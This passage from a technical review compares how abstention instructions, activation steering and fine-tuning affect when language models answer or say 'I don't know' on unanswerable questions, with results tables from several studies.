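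The research covers unanswerable questions and explicitly excludes wrong answers to answerable ones. The circuit may work differently when a model has only partly learned a name.

### Shifting and sharpening

An abstention instruction could lower all these margins by the same amount, which would make the model less likely to answer, whether or not it would be right. Or it could lower them mainly where the model would be wrong, which would make the margin a better predictor of whether the model's answer would be right. The table shows both possibilities for six invented questions. The model answers whenever the margin is positive.

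| Answer the model would give | No instruction | Shifting: every margin falls by 5 | Sharpening: only wrong answers' margins fall by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +10 | +5 | +10 |
| Right | +6 | +1 | +6 |
| Right | +2 | −3 | +2 |
| Wrong | +8 | +3 | +3 |
| Wrong | +4 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −7 | −7 |

Without the instruction, the model gives three right answers and two wrong ones. Shifting removes one error but also one right answer, while sharpening removes the same error and keeps all three right answers. Removing the last error by shifting alone would require lowering every margin by more than 8, which would leave only one right answer. No shift changes the order of the questions, so AUROC stays at 0.67, but sharpening raises it to 0.89.

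Shifting removes the answers with the lowest margins first, unlike withholding answers at random. If the margins already partly predict correctness, shifting alone can make a model's abstentions selective. GPT-5 mini's informedness of 0.35 on PopQA is therefore no evidence that the instruction sharpened anything. An instruction could also lower margins by uneven amounts unrelated to correctness, which would make the model's choices about when to answer worse.

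Psychologists use signal detection theory to make the same distinction. Sensitivity is how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before responding. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which models had to decide when to call a software tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it most of the time.

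Let H be the share of questions on which the model abstains when it should, and F the share on which it abstains when it should not, each measured within its own group of questions. The function z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution.

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A lower criterion (c) means the model abstains more readily. Another of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments changed almost nothing but the criterion. When they moderately amplified the components that promote abstention, the models answered 20% of the unanswerable questions instead of 30%, but abstained on 42% of the answerable ones instead of 32%. Calculated from the average rates, d′ rose only from 1.00 to 1.07, while c fell from −0.03 to −0.32.

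Sharpening is also possible in principle. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to decide whether to answer, using the circuit's separate contributions instead of their total. It made the right choice on 81% of questions, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin, and reduced needless abstention from 32% to 13%. The models' components therefore contain useful information that the margin doesn't reflect. However, the network learned to use that information from labelled examples, so the result doesn't show that a sentence in the prompt could do the same.

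### What changes in behaviour suggest

Most of the behavioural evidence suggests that the instruction shifts the model's criterion. The most thorough test concerns safety refusals, so it is only an analogy. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. Of the variation that other factors left unexplained, the kind of prompt accounted for about 29% for the criterion and 8% for sensitivity. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that emphasised refusal than under prompts that emphasised answering.

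Prompts resembling an abstention instruction, such as "Answer only when the evidence supports it", had an average d′ of 2.25, slightly below the 2.46 for prompts that emphasised answering. Clearer instructions also made models refuse more without reliably making them better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

Another analogy comes from models that judged whether a text was written by AI. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares prompts that give the proportion of AI-written texts as 20% with prompts that give it as 80%. The higher figure made models more likely to answer "AI" in two thirds of the comparisons, while their sensitivity stayed about the same.

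Zong and colleagues' results on PopQA are more relevant. The results for their different GPT-5 mini prompts fell near a single curve of risk against abstention, as they would if each prompt shifted the margins by a different amount. But such shifts can't explain every result. GPT-3 answered more TriviaQA questions, and at lower risk, when prompted with examples taken from its own errors than when given a plain instruction. The examples must have changed which questions it declined as well as how many.

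Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested a cautious instruction directly. They turned SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions and recorded how much probability GPT-4o gave its chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain and a prompt that included "It's better to be safe than sorry." Right answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0% of all questions, and wrong ones from 36.3% to 13.4%. The model therefore lost more right answers than it avoided wrong ones, for an informedness of about 0.10. (The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did, which may have encouraged needless abstention.)

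GPT-4o's original confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90. A simple cut-off on those scores would have kept more right answers than the instruction did at the same coverage. The model's abstentions depended only loosely on confidence, so the instruction acted more like a noisy shift toward abstaining than an improvement in separating right answers from wrong ones.

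In a later experiment, Kumaran and colleagues varied a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. The model's original confidence scores, recorded before it had seen any threshold or option to abstain, still predicted abstention at every threshold. The researchers conclude that the threshold changes the decision to abstain but leaves the model's confidence fundamentally unchanged. However, scores recorded before the instruction can't show whether the instruction changed the model's confidence.

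### Activations with and without a hint

Finding out what the instruction changes requires comparing a model's internal state on the same questions with and without it. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) came closest to this in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They gave three instruction-tuned models questions with a passage that might not contain the answer. One prompt only asked for an answer, and the other added a hint about what to do if the question was unanswerable.

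For each prompt, they trained a simple classifier to detect unanswerable questions from the activations in the last layer. The table shows F1 scores for Flan-UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters. The last column shows the score for calling every question unanswerable, calculated from the number of questions of each kind.

| Questions | Model's replies: no hint | Model's replies: hint | Classifier: no hint | Classifier: hint | Always "unanswerable" |
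|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 46.3% | 92.3% | 90.4% | 89.9% | 67% |
| Natural Questions | 13.8% | 83.9% | 87.3% | 87.9% | 82% |
| MuSiQue | 6.8% | 67.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 57% |

The hint greatly changed the model's replies but hardly changed what the classifier could detect. Flan-UL2 already encoded the information without the hint but mostly didn't use it in its replies. Always abstaining would have scored almost as well on Natural Questions, which makes the gain there less impressive, but on SQuAD 2.0 the model clearly became selective. The hint also lowered exact-match accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 7.1 points across the three models.

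The model does seem to use this information. When Slobodkin and colleagues erased the part of the activations that separated the two kinds of question, Flan-UL2's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1% to 31.2%. (This test used a slightly different way of generating replies, so its starting score differs from the table.)

The stable classifier scores don't settle the question in favour of shifting. A classifier measures how much information the activations contain, while the margin measures how much of that information reaches the decision. The hint could have sharpened the margin by making the model rely more on information it already had, which would leave the classifier's score unchanged.

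Another of their results supports shifting. When the model was given no hint, they looked at its next most likely replies as well as its top one. For unanswerable questions, these often included a reply saying that the question couldn't be answered. Choosing such a reply whenever one appeared did little harm on answerable questions. The model was apparently already close to abstaining on many of the questions where it should, so a modest shift could have been enough. This evidence comes from older models answering questions about a passage, not recalling facts from memory.

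None of these studies measured the commit-abstain margin with and without an abstention instruction, so it is plausible but not established that the instruction mainly shifts the margins. Researchers could test this with Nguyen and colleagues' method on questions like those in PopQA. They would record the margin for each question under both prompts and compare how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC. If the margins fell but AUROC stayed the same, the instruction would only be shifting them.

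## How does the instruction compare with steering?

Rewording an instruction gives a developer only rough control over coverage, whereas a developer can adjust the strength of steering in small steps. However, steering requires access to the model's activations, which companies don't give to outside users of their closed models.

### How steering works

Itai and colleagues got their abstention vectors for Qwen3-4B, as described earlier, by subtracting average activations on matched questions. The length of such a vector varies between layers, so they divided it by its own length, which leaves only a direction. They then multiplied the direction by a chosen strength, m, and added it to one layer while the model ran:

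new activation = old activation + m × direction

A positive m makes the model abstain more, and a negative m makes it abstain less. The effects were clearest in the middle layers, at a strength of 16. In the early layers, the same addition often reduced the output to repeated words. Random vectors had no effect, so the result depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model's activations.

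Hasanov and colleagues built their vector from sparse autoencoder features instead. For the image tests, they wrote 25,000 questions, 20,000 of them unanswerable, for example because they asked about an object that wasn't in the picture. They kept the unanswerable questions on which LLaVA-1.6 already chose "Unanswerable" and the answerable ones it got right, and looked for the features whose activity differed most between the two groups. The vector adds the directions of the top three abstention features and subtracts those of the top three answering features. They applied it only while the model read the prompt, and it slowed the model by about 1%.

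Adding the same vector to every input pushes the model to abstain on answerable questions too, so Hasanov and colleagues also used a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the vector. The gate depends on u, the average activity of the abstention features on the current question. A is the average value of u on questions where the model should abstain, and C is the average on questions where it should answer.

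gate = σ((u − midpoint) ÷ T), where midpoint = (A + C) ÷ 2 and T = (A − C) ÷ 4

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For the strongest abstention feature in layer 24, A was 19.9 and C was 4.5. If the gate used that feature alone, a typical unanswerable question would receive 88% of the steering, a typical answerable question 12%, and a question with u at the midpoint of 12.2 would receive half. A gate like this amplifies signs of unanswerability that the model already encodes, so it has little effect on questions that don't activate those features.

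### UNK-VQA

*Dr. No* compares an abstention instruction with steering most directly. On the image questions in UNK-VQA, the instruction made LLaVA far too cautious and hardly changed Qwen3.5-2B, as described earlier. The table adds the results for steering.

| Model and method | Answerable | Unanswerable | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, untreated | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6, instruction | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
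| LLaVA-1.6, steering | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, untreated | 43.4% | 12.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, instruction | 43.0% | 16.4% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, steering | 32.4% | 50.9% | 39.6% |

For steering on LLaVA, the harmonic mean is 2 × 31.5 × 50.3 ÷ (31.5 + 50.3) = 38.7%. These scores are low for four-option questions, where choosing at random would get 25% of each kind right. Steering brought the two models to almost the same balance because Hasanov and colleagues tuned it separately for each, whereas the instruction had no setting to tune.

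LLaVA's low score with the instruction doesn't mean that the model chose badly when to abstain. Hasanov and colleagues also tested adding a fixed number to the model's score for the "Unanswerable" option, which shifts every question towards abstention by the same amount. The next table orders the results roughly by how cautious each method made LLaVA.

| Method | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
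| Fixed addition of 1 | 31.2% | 43.3% |
| Steering, strength 5 | 31.5% | 50.3% |
| Fixed addition of 2 | 29.4% | 53.8% |
| Steering, strength 7 | 29.5% | 54.4% |
| Fixed addition of 5 | 9.2% | 88.4% |
| Instruction | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Fixed addition of 7 | 0.8% | 99.2% |

The instruction's result is close to a line between the results for fixed additions of 5 and 7, so it had much the same effect as a very large uniform shift. A milder wording might have produced results near those of steering. Steering was 7 points more accurate than the fixed addition of 1 on unanswerable questions, with about the same accuracy on answerable ones. At a slightly more cautious setting, steering's lead shrank to 0.6 points.

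The selected features contribute something. Replacing them with randomly chosen ones gave a harmonic mean of 35.6%, barely above the untreated model's.

### Mismatched options, mathematics and linked facts

MM-UPD, the paired image benchmark described earlier, has three subsets. In one, the correct option is missing; in another, the options don't fit the question; and in the third, the question doesn't fit the image. Each score below is the share of pairs in which LLaVA got both versions right.

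| Problem | Untreated | Instruction | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option missing | 24.6% | 37.7% | 30.2% | 39.5% |
| Options don't fit the question | 37.2% | 50.5% | 45.5% | 55.5% |
| Question doesn't fit the image | 53.4% | 52.3% | 57.6% | 52.5% |

In Hasanov and colleagues' results, the instruction to abstain outperformed steering on two of the three subsets, by 7.5 and 5 points, although they write that steering did better on all three. Averaged over the subsets, the instruction scored 46.8%, steering 44.4% and the combination 49.2%. The 95% intervals for the instruction and the combination overlap, so the benefit of adding steering is uncertain. It is also unclear whether the steering scores are for steering alone, because the same scores are labeled in an appendix table as results with the instruction.

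With Qwen3.5-2B, steering won on all three subsets and averaged 53.8%, compared with 46.3% for the instruction. Using both raised the average to 55.6%.

For text, Hasanov and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-2B on three sets of mathematics problems from *AbstentionBench*. The harmonic mean of its scores on answerable and unanswerable problems was 71.1% without either method, 74.2% with the instruction and 77.6% with steering. Steering scored higher than the instruction on both answerable problems (69.2% against 67.5%) and unanswerable ones (88.2% against 82.4%). The steering vector came from a different collection of solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems, so the test problems were similar to those used to build it.

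Combining the instruction with steering scored 65.7% on the mathematics problems, worse than no treatment. Abstention on unanswerable problems rose to 93.2%, but accuracy on answerable ones fell to 50.7%. One possible reason is that Hasanov and colleagues had calibrated the gate with a different system prompt, which the abstention instruction replaced.

Neither method helped on MuSiQue, whose questions require linking facts from several passages. The model's harmonic mean was 61.1% with neither, 51.6% with the instruction and 59.9% with steering. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that the model detects the missing link only as it combines the facts, whereas their features reflect what it has detected by the end of the prompt.

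Simple confidence filters came close to steering or beat it. The best filter scored 37.3% on UNK-VQA with LLaVA and 76.1% on mathematics with Qwen, both just below steering. On MM-UPD, the best filters averaged 48.1% with LLaVA and 55.7% with Qwen, both above steering. Picking the best of six filters after seeing the results slightly inflates these scores. The filters don't need access to the model's activations, although some need the probabilities it assigns to its words.

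### A tuned method against an untuned prompt

Hasanov and colleagues tuned the steering method much more than the instruction. They report only one fixed instruction, but for steering they used validation questions to choose among 216 combinations of layer, number of features, strength, mode and gate. The comparison therefore shows that tuned steering can beat one untuned prompt, but it doesn't show that steering beats prompting in general.

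Another of their tests suggests that a change of wording alone might have achieved almost as much as steering. They renamed LLaVA's "Unanswerable" option "The image does not provide enough information". Without steering, accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 33.2% to 46.1%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 32.9%. The harmonic mean of the two new accuracies was 38.4%, compared with 38.7% for steering with the original name.

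However, Hasanov and colleagues report a mean of 34.8% for the renamed option, which doesn't match their accuracies. They also report a mean of 38.4% for steering with that option, but the accuracies give 36.4%. If the accuracies are right, renaming the option did as much as steering, and adding steering to it made the balance worse.

### The instruction in stronger models

LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen3.5-2B are small models, and the instruction can be much more selective in larger ones. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 models on pairs of simulated videos. One video in each pair shows how a physical event ends, while the other hides the outcome or stops too early to predict it. It also included unanswerable questions about complete videos. The table shows how often models abstained with a plain prompt and with an instruction to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient.

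| Model | Unanswerable: plain | Unanswerable: instruction | Answerable: plain | Answerable: instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 30% | 86% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 9% | 57% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 2.8% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28% | 39% | 1.1% | 8.9% |

The instruction raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention on unanswerable questions by 56 points, with a loss of about 3 points on answerable ones. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the gain was 11 points and the loss almost 8. The models also differ in training, so size may not fully explain the difference. But the models that researchers can steer tend to be small and open, and in this test such models followed the instruction least selectively. If steering outperforms the instruction in one of them, that is therefore weak evidence about how the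 two would compare in a leading model.

Pramono and colleagues also found a direction in a single layer of Qwen3-VL 8B that could be used to make the model abstain or keep it from abstaining. The open models therefore had an internal signal that could be steered, even though they responded poorly to the instruction.

### Steering on unknown names

Che and Li repeated Ferrando and colleagues' experiment with the unknown-name feature. They asked 400 questions about cities, films, players and songs that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B didn't know, whereas the tests above used unanswerable questions. Steering raised the model's abstention rate from 33% to 79%.

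The result depends on how abstentions are counted. Che and Li used a language model to classify the replies, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators. On the same replies, the original method, which searches for set phrases, counted 130 abstentions without steering and 369 with it. The two methods nearly agreed on the unsteered replies, but the phrase search counted 53 more abstentions among the steered ones, giving a rate of 92% instead of 79%. A phrase search can miscount a reply that expresses doubt and then answers anyway, and strong steering may produce more of these replies.

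Even the stricter count includes some poor replies. In 105 of the 316 abstentions, the model rejected the name or the premise of the question, for example by saying that the subject didn't exist. The names came from Wikidata, a public database of real people, places and works, so many of these rejections were probably false.

Che and Li didn't test an instruction on these questions, so their experiment can't show whether steering is better than one. The model couldn't answer any of the questions, so we also can't tell how many correct answers the steering would have removed. The steering pushed the feature far beyond its ordinary range, and when Che and Li kept it within that range, abstention rose by only 1.5 points.

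### Steering away from invented answers

In an earlier paper, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) did combine steering with instructions. They used GPT-4 to write two-option questions in which one option was a hallucination. They recorded Llama 2's activations at the letter of each option and averaged the differences between the two to get a hallucination vector. They then subtracted this vector at every token after the user's prompt. The table shows the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter chat model gave to the hallucinated option on 50 new questions.

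| System prompt | No steering | Steering away from hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Against hallucination | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Steering reduced the probability of a hallucinated answer by 0.12, and the system prompt reduced it by 0.07. Adding the prompt to steering did not reduce it further. The difference of 0.05 between the two methods is small for a test of only 50 questions. A model choosing at random would score 0.50. Steering had a larger effect in the opposite direction, raising the probability to 0.78.

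This experiment also gave steering an advantage, because the vector came from questions in the same format as the test, while the system prompt described the desired behaviour only in general terms. It measured which of two supplied answers the model preferred, so it can't show how often a steered model would say "I don't know" when answering freely. Panickssery and colleagues found that stronger steering made free-form text worse, which limits how strongly a developer can steer.

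### Abstaining from a named topic

The comparison that covers the most models uses a different task. Vasisht and colleagues built *SELECT*, a benchmark that tests whether a model can decline questions about a named harmless topic, such as rivers, while still answering questions about related topics, such as oceans.

Their steering method uses two vectors. The software uses the first to detect the topic, by comparing the direction of a question's activations with that of activations for known examples. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the software adds the second vector, which makes the model refuse. This gate is either on or off, unlike the gradual one in *Dr. No*.

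| Model | Declined the topic: instruction | Instruction and examples | Steering | Answered related topics: instruction | Instruction and examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 25% | 99% | 82% | 98% | 23% | 91% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 96% | 80% | 92% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 97% | 98% | 79% | 69% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 76% | 90% | 49% | 95% | 91% |

Steering was the most consistent method. With steering, every model declined at least 80% of questions on the topic and answered at least 79% of questions on related topics. The effect of the plain instruction varied from almost none in Gemma 2 2B to severe overcaution in Mistral 7B, much as the effect of the instruction in *Dr. No* varied between Qwen and LLaVA. But the plain instruction beat steering on both measures in Gemma 2 9B, and the two methods were practically tied in Llama.

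Part of this consistency again comes from tuning, because Vasisht and colleagues used examples to choose the layers, strength and threshold. The task also suits a gate, since a question about rivers usually mentions a river, whereas a question the model can't answer may contain no such clue.

### Prompting and steering in general

Outside abstention, simple steering methods usually do worse than a prompt. To find out why, Heyman and Vandeputte (*Steer Like the LLM*, 2026) ran models on the same text with and without an instruction and measured the difference in activations. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at the same strength to every token, so it changes activations at many tokens that the instruction would barely affect.

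Their alternative calculates a separate strength for each token from the activations at that token. They trained it to reproduce the changes a prompt makes, using examples in which the prompt had worked. They compared it with other methods on AxBench, a benchmark that measures how well a method brings each of 500 concepts into a model's replies. Scores run from 0 to 2 and combine the presence of the concept with fluency and relevance.

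| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Vector from average differences | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Steering trained to imitate prompts, all layers | 0.87 | 1.12 |

The two simple methods, which resemble those used for abstention, scored less than a third as high as the prompt. Steering that imitated prompts scored higher than the prompt itself on both models, though its replies on the smaller model were noticeably less relevant. In most of the models tested, prompting did better than this kind of steering on requests for particular formats.

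Nobody has reported using this method for abstention. It would need an instruction that already works, because the steering is trained on successful prompted replies. But developers could discard the cases where the instruction made the model abstain wrongly and train the steering only on the good decisions.

Heyman and Vandeputte found that combining prompts with steering helped models follow format requests. Gemma 2 9B followed 93% of them with the best combination and 86% with the prompt alone. In *Dr. No*, the combination often hurt, probably because the tasks differ. Two methods that each encourage abstention can together make a model abstain far too much, while there is little risk of a model following a formatting rule too closely.

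How long the steering lasts also matters. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered four models for only one or five tokens, starting at the end of the prompt. This often kept much of the effect of steering the whole reply and did less damage to accuracy on other tasks. Brief steering may also be enough for an abstention vector, because the choice between "I don't know" and an answer usually comes at the start of a reply.

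In Zhu and Zhu's tests, the better method depended on the task. Prompts worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting a mathematical answer in a box, while steering worked better for refusing harmful requests and for giving the answer without a box. They suggest that the models tend to box their answers, so the prompt for plain text had to counteract that tendency. If abstention works the same way, steering should help most in models that keep answering despite the instruction, as Qwen3.5-2B did on UNK-VQA.

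## How does the instruction compare with fine-tuning?

Unlike steering, fine-tuning also trains the model to answer questions, which makes it harder to compare with an instruction. A fine-tuned model may therefore make fewer errors without being better at deciding when to abstain.

### Two ways to train abstention

Fine-tuning with labels trains the model to imitate target replies, which are a correct answer to each question it knew before training and "I don't know" to the rest. The labels can become outdated as training changes what the model knows.

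Fine-tuning with rewards needs no labels for what the model knows. The model writes several replies to each question, and the software scores them, typically by the +1, 0 and −1 scheme described earlier. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If a group contains two errors and two abstentions, the average is −0.5, so the model learns to abstain more on such questions. If the two errors were right answers instead, the average would be +0.5 and the model would learn to abstain less.

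### Llama 2, prompted and trained

Cheng and colleagues compared their instruction with five ways of training Llama-2-7b-chat, all using only TriviaQA questions. The truthful rate again counts right answers plus abstentions on questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

| Method | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: truthful | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
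| Instruction | 37.36% | 66.93% | 19.75% | 61.47% |
| Supervised training on labels | 28.57% | 74.75% | 15.93% | 69.92% |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 39.30% | 77.89% | 20.91% | 66.51% |
| Best of ten replies | 38.37% | 78.96% | 20.55% | 67.95% |
| Reward training (PPO) | 35.90% | 76.47% | 23.13% | 65.21% |
| Supervised, with caution levels | 27.36% | 75.91% | 15.40% | 72.30% |
| Always abstaining | 0% | 54.95% | 0% | 75.35% |

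Supervised training raised the truthful rate on TriviaQA by almost 8 points, but the trained model gave about a quarter fewer correct answers than it did with the instruction. It declined to answer 43% of the questions it had answered correctly ten times out of ten before training.

Preference training avoided this loss. It uses pairs of replies to the same question, where a right answer is preferred to "I don't know" if the question is known, and "I don't know" is preferred to a wrong answer if it is unknown. On both datasets, the resulting model gave more right answers than the prompted one and abstained on more of the unknown questions. Using a separate scoring model to choose the best of ten replies also improved both measures. These two results are the strongest in the study because they don't depend on how much an abstention is worth.

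On Natural Questions, always abstaining beats every method, and the more questions a trained model answers correctly, the lower its truthful rate. On TriviaQA, every method, including the instruction, beats always abstaining.

The labels also have to be made for the model being trained. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on labels made for another chat model, Baichuan2-7B, Llama 2 declined to answer 81% of the questions it knew. Its truthful rate on TriviaQA was 61.9%, five points lower than with the instruction alone.

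### The same comparison on a second model

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, repeated the test on Llama 2 and added Mistral-7B-Instruct. They also proposed a method that sorts questions into known, uncertain and unknown, and trains the model to internally represent a question paired with a good reply differently from the same question paired with a bad one. For uncertain questions, the good reply is the right answer instead of "I don't know".

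| Model and questions | Right: instruction | Right: supervised | Right: contrastive | Truthful: instruction | Truthful: supervised | Truthful: contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, TriviaQA | 37.4% | 28.0% | 37.3% | 66.9% | 73.2% | 78.2% |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 19.7% | 32.8% | 21.8% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 67.2% |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 50.8% | 31.4% | 24.4% | 56.7% | 72.2% | 73.5% |
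| Mistral, Natural Questions | 23.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% | 44.4% | 70.2% | 77.0% |

The results on TriviaQA with Llama 2 closely match the earlier ones, but those on Natural Questions don't. Supervised training gave 32.8% right answers here, compared with 15.9% in the earlier study, and its truthful rate fell slightly below the instruction's. The two studies used different training times and learning rates, so "supervised training on labels" can evidently produce quite different models.

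Mistral followed the instruction much less often than Llama 2 did, so training had more room to improve it. But supervised training reduced its right answers on Natural Questions by four fifths. Of the contrastive model's 77.0% score there, 67.7 points came from correct abstentions. At least 67.7% of the questions must therefore have been labelled unknown, and a model that always abstained would have scored at least that much.

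On the invented entities in ALCUNA, where the instruction already works well, supervised training raised correct abstention only from 90.3% to 96.6%.

Li and colleagues also gave Llama 2 retrieved documents for 1,000 questions. Without documents, the truthful rate was 58.7% with the instruction and 66.9% after contrastive training. With documents, the rates were 68.3% and 71.2%. Adding documents to the prompted model raised the rate slightly more than training did (9.6 points compared with 8.2), and training added only 2.9 points when the model had documents.

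### Reward training against an instruction

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the reward scheme described above. Their prompting baseline includes an explicit abstention instruction: "If you are uncertain or don't know the answer, answer 'I don't know'". They compared this baseline with TruthRL and with R-Tuning, a form of supervised training on labels. For R-Tuning, they labelled a question unknown only if all 256 sampled replies were wrong, a far more lenient rule than the one used for Llama 2.

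The table shows results averaged over four question sets (CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue), without retrieved documents. The models were trained only on CRAG. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 54% |
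| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

R-Tuning made Llama abstain three times as often as the instruction did, but the share of its given answers that were wrong stayed the same. Withholding the prompted model's answers at random would have worked as well. On Qwen, R-Tuning was more selective about which answers to withhold, but the model lost more than half of its right answers.

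TruthRL did far better. Per 100 questions, it removed 33 of Llama's errors while losing one right answer, and 49 of Qwen's errors while losing four. When Llama also received documents, its errors fell from 54.1% to 18.8% and its right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%.

If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, a model that always abstains scores zero. The prompted models averaged −39 points per 100 questions (Qwen) and −21 (Llama) without documents, and the R-Tuned models also scored below zero. TruthRL averaged +6 with Qwen and +11 with Llama, but it scored below zero with both models on MuSiQue.

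The comparison is still somewhat unfair to prompting, because Wei and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths but report only one wording of the instruction. With that wording, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on only 16% of questions, while a model of the same family and size abstained on 53% of a different set of questions when given Moon's "I abstain" line. A stricter wording would probably have removed many more errors, but nobody knows how many correct answers it would also have removed.

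Stronger models gained less from training. On CRAG, the score (right answers minus wrong answers) rose by 32 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 11 for Qwen2.5-32B and 8.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. The two larger models already scored much higher with the instruction before training.

Training can also make a model decline questions it could otherwise answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the prompted model got 83.0% right. After R-Tuning on CRAG, the model declined 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right. When trained with TruthRL instead, it got 84.6% right.

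### When the instruction does as well

A smaller study had less favourable results for reward training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) told models to answer medical exam questions "only if you are certain", then trained them with that prompt in place. The table shows results for Qwen-3-4B at four values of the abstention reward, where a right answer earned +1 and an error −1.

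| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Trained, abstention earns −0.5 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Trained, abstention earns −0.25 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Trained, abstention earns 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| Trained, abstention earns +0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The instruction alone produced more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the first two trained versions. The third version lost ten points of right answers and removed almost no errors. Only the last version clearly reduced errors, and it lost one right answer for each error it avoided. The test set had about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but none of the trained versions showed gains like those from TruthRL.

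In practice, reward training also depends on the instruction, because it can only reinforce abstentions that the model produces. Jha and colleagues found that Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model, almost never abstained on open-ended mathematics problems, even when told to answer only if certain. Reward training left the model's abstention rate at zero but reduced its errors from 54% to 34% by making it better at mathematics.

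### Better answers or better abstention?

The Granite result is an extreme case of a general problem. TruthRL's Llama gave 31.0 right and 20.5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Selecting the same number of answers from the prompted model, with perfect knowledge of which were right, would have given 32.1 right and 19.4 wrong. Training probably improved some of the model's answers, rather than teaching it to select almost perfectly.

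Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects on three models and three sets of factual questions. They retrained TruthRL for each combination and compared it with the starting model plus a confidence filter, at matched coverage. Their formula divides the risk at coverage c into parts:

risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

- r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything.
- A is answering ability, the number of errors that training corrected minus the number of right answers it spoiled, divided by the number of questions answered.
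- D is distinguishing ability, the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong.

A filter does not change the answers, so its A is zero. The best filter in this test used semantic entropy, which samples ten more replies to each question, groups them by meaning, and treats disagreement as a sign of error.

The next table shows one case, Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, with the rates converted into counts per 1,000 questions. With either method, the model answers 727 questions and withholds an answer to the other 273.

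| | TruthRL | Semantic entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the starting model | 398 | 398 |
| Errors withheld | 235 | 237 |
| Errors corrected, net | 45 | 0 |
| Errors left | 118 | 161 |
| Risk | 16.2% | 22.1% |

The filter withheld slightly more errors than the trained model did. TruthRL had the lower risk only because it answered more questions correctly.

The average over all nine combinations shows the same pattern. Of the questions on which TruthRL withheld an answer, the starting model would have got 84.3% wrong, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy. The figure was 74.8% for asking the model whether its own answer was true and 59.5% for using the probability of the answer's words, barely above the 55% expected from random withholding. TruthRL's answering ability was positive in every case and averaged 5.1 points.

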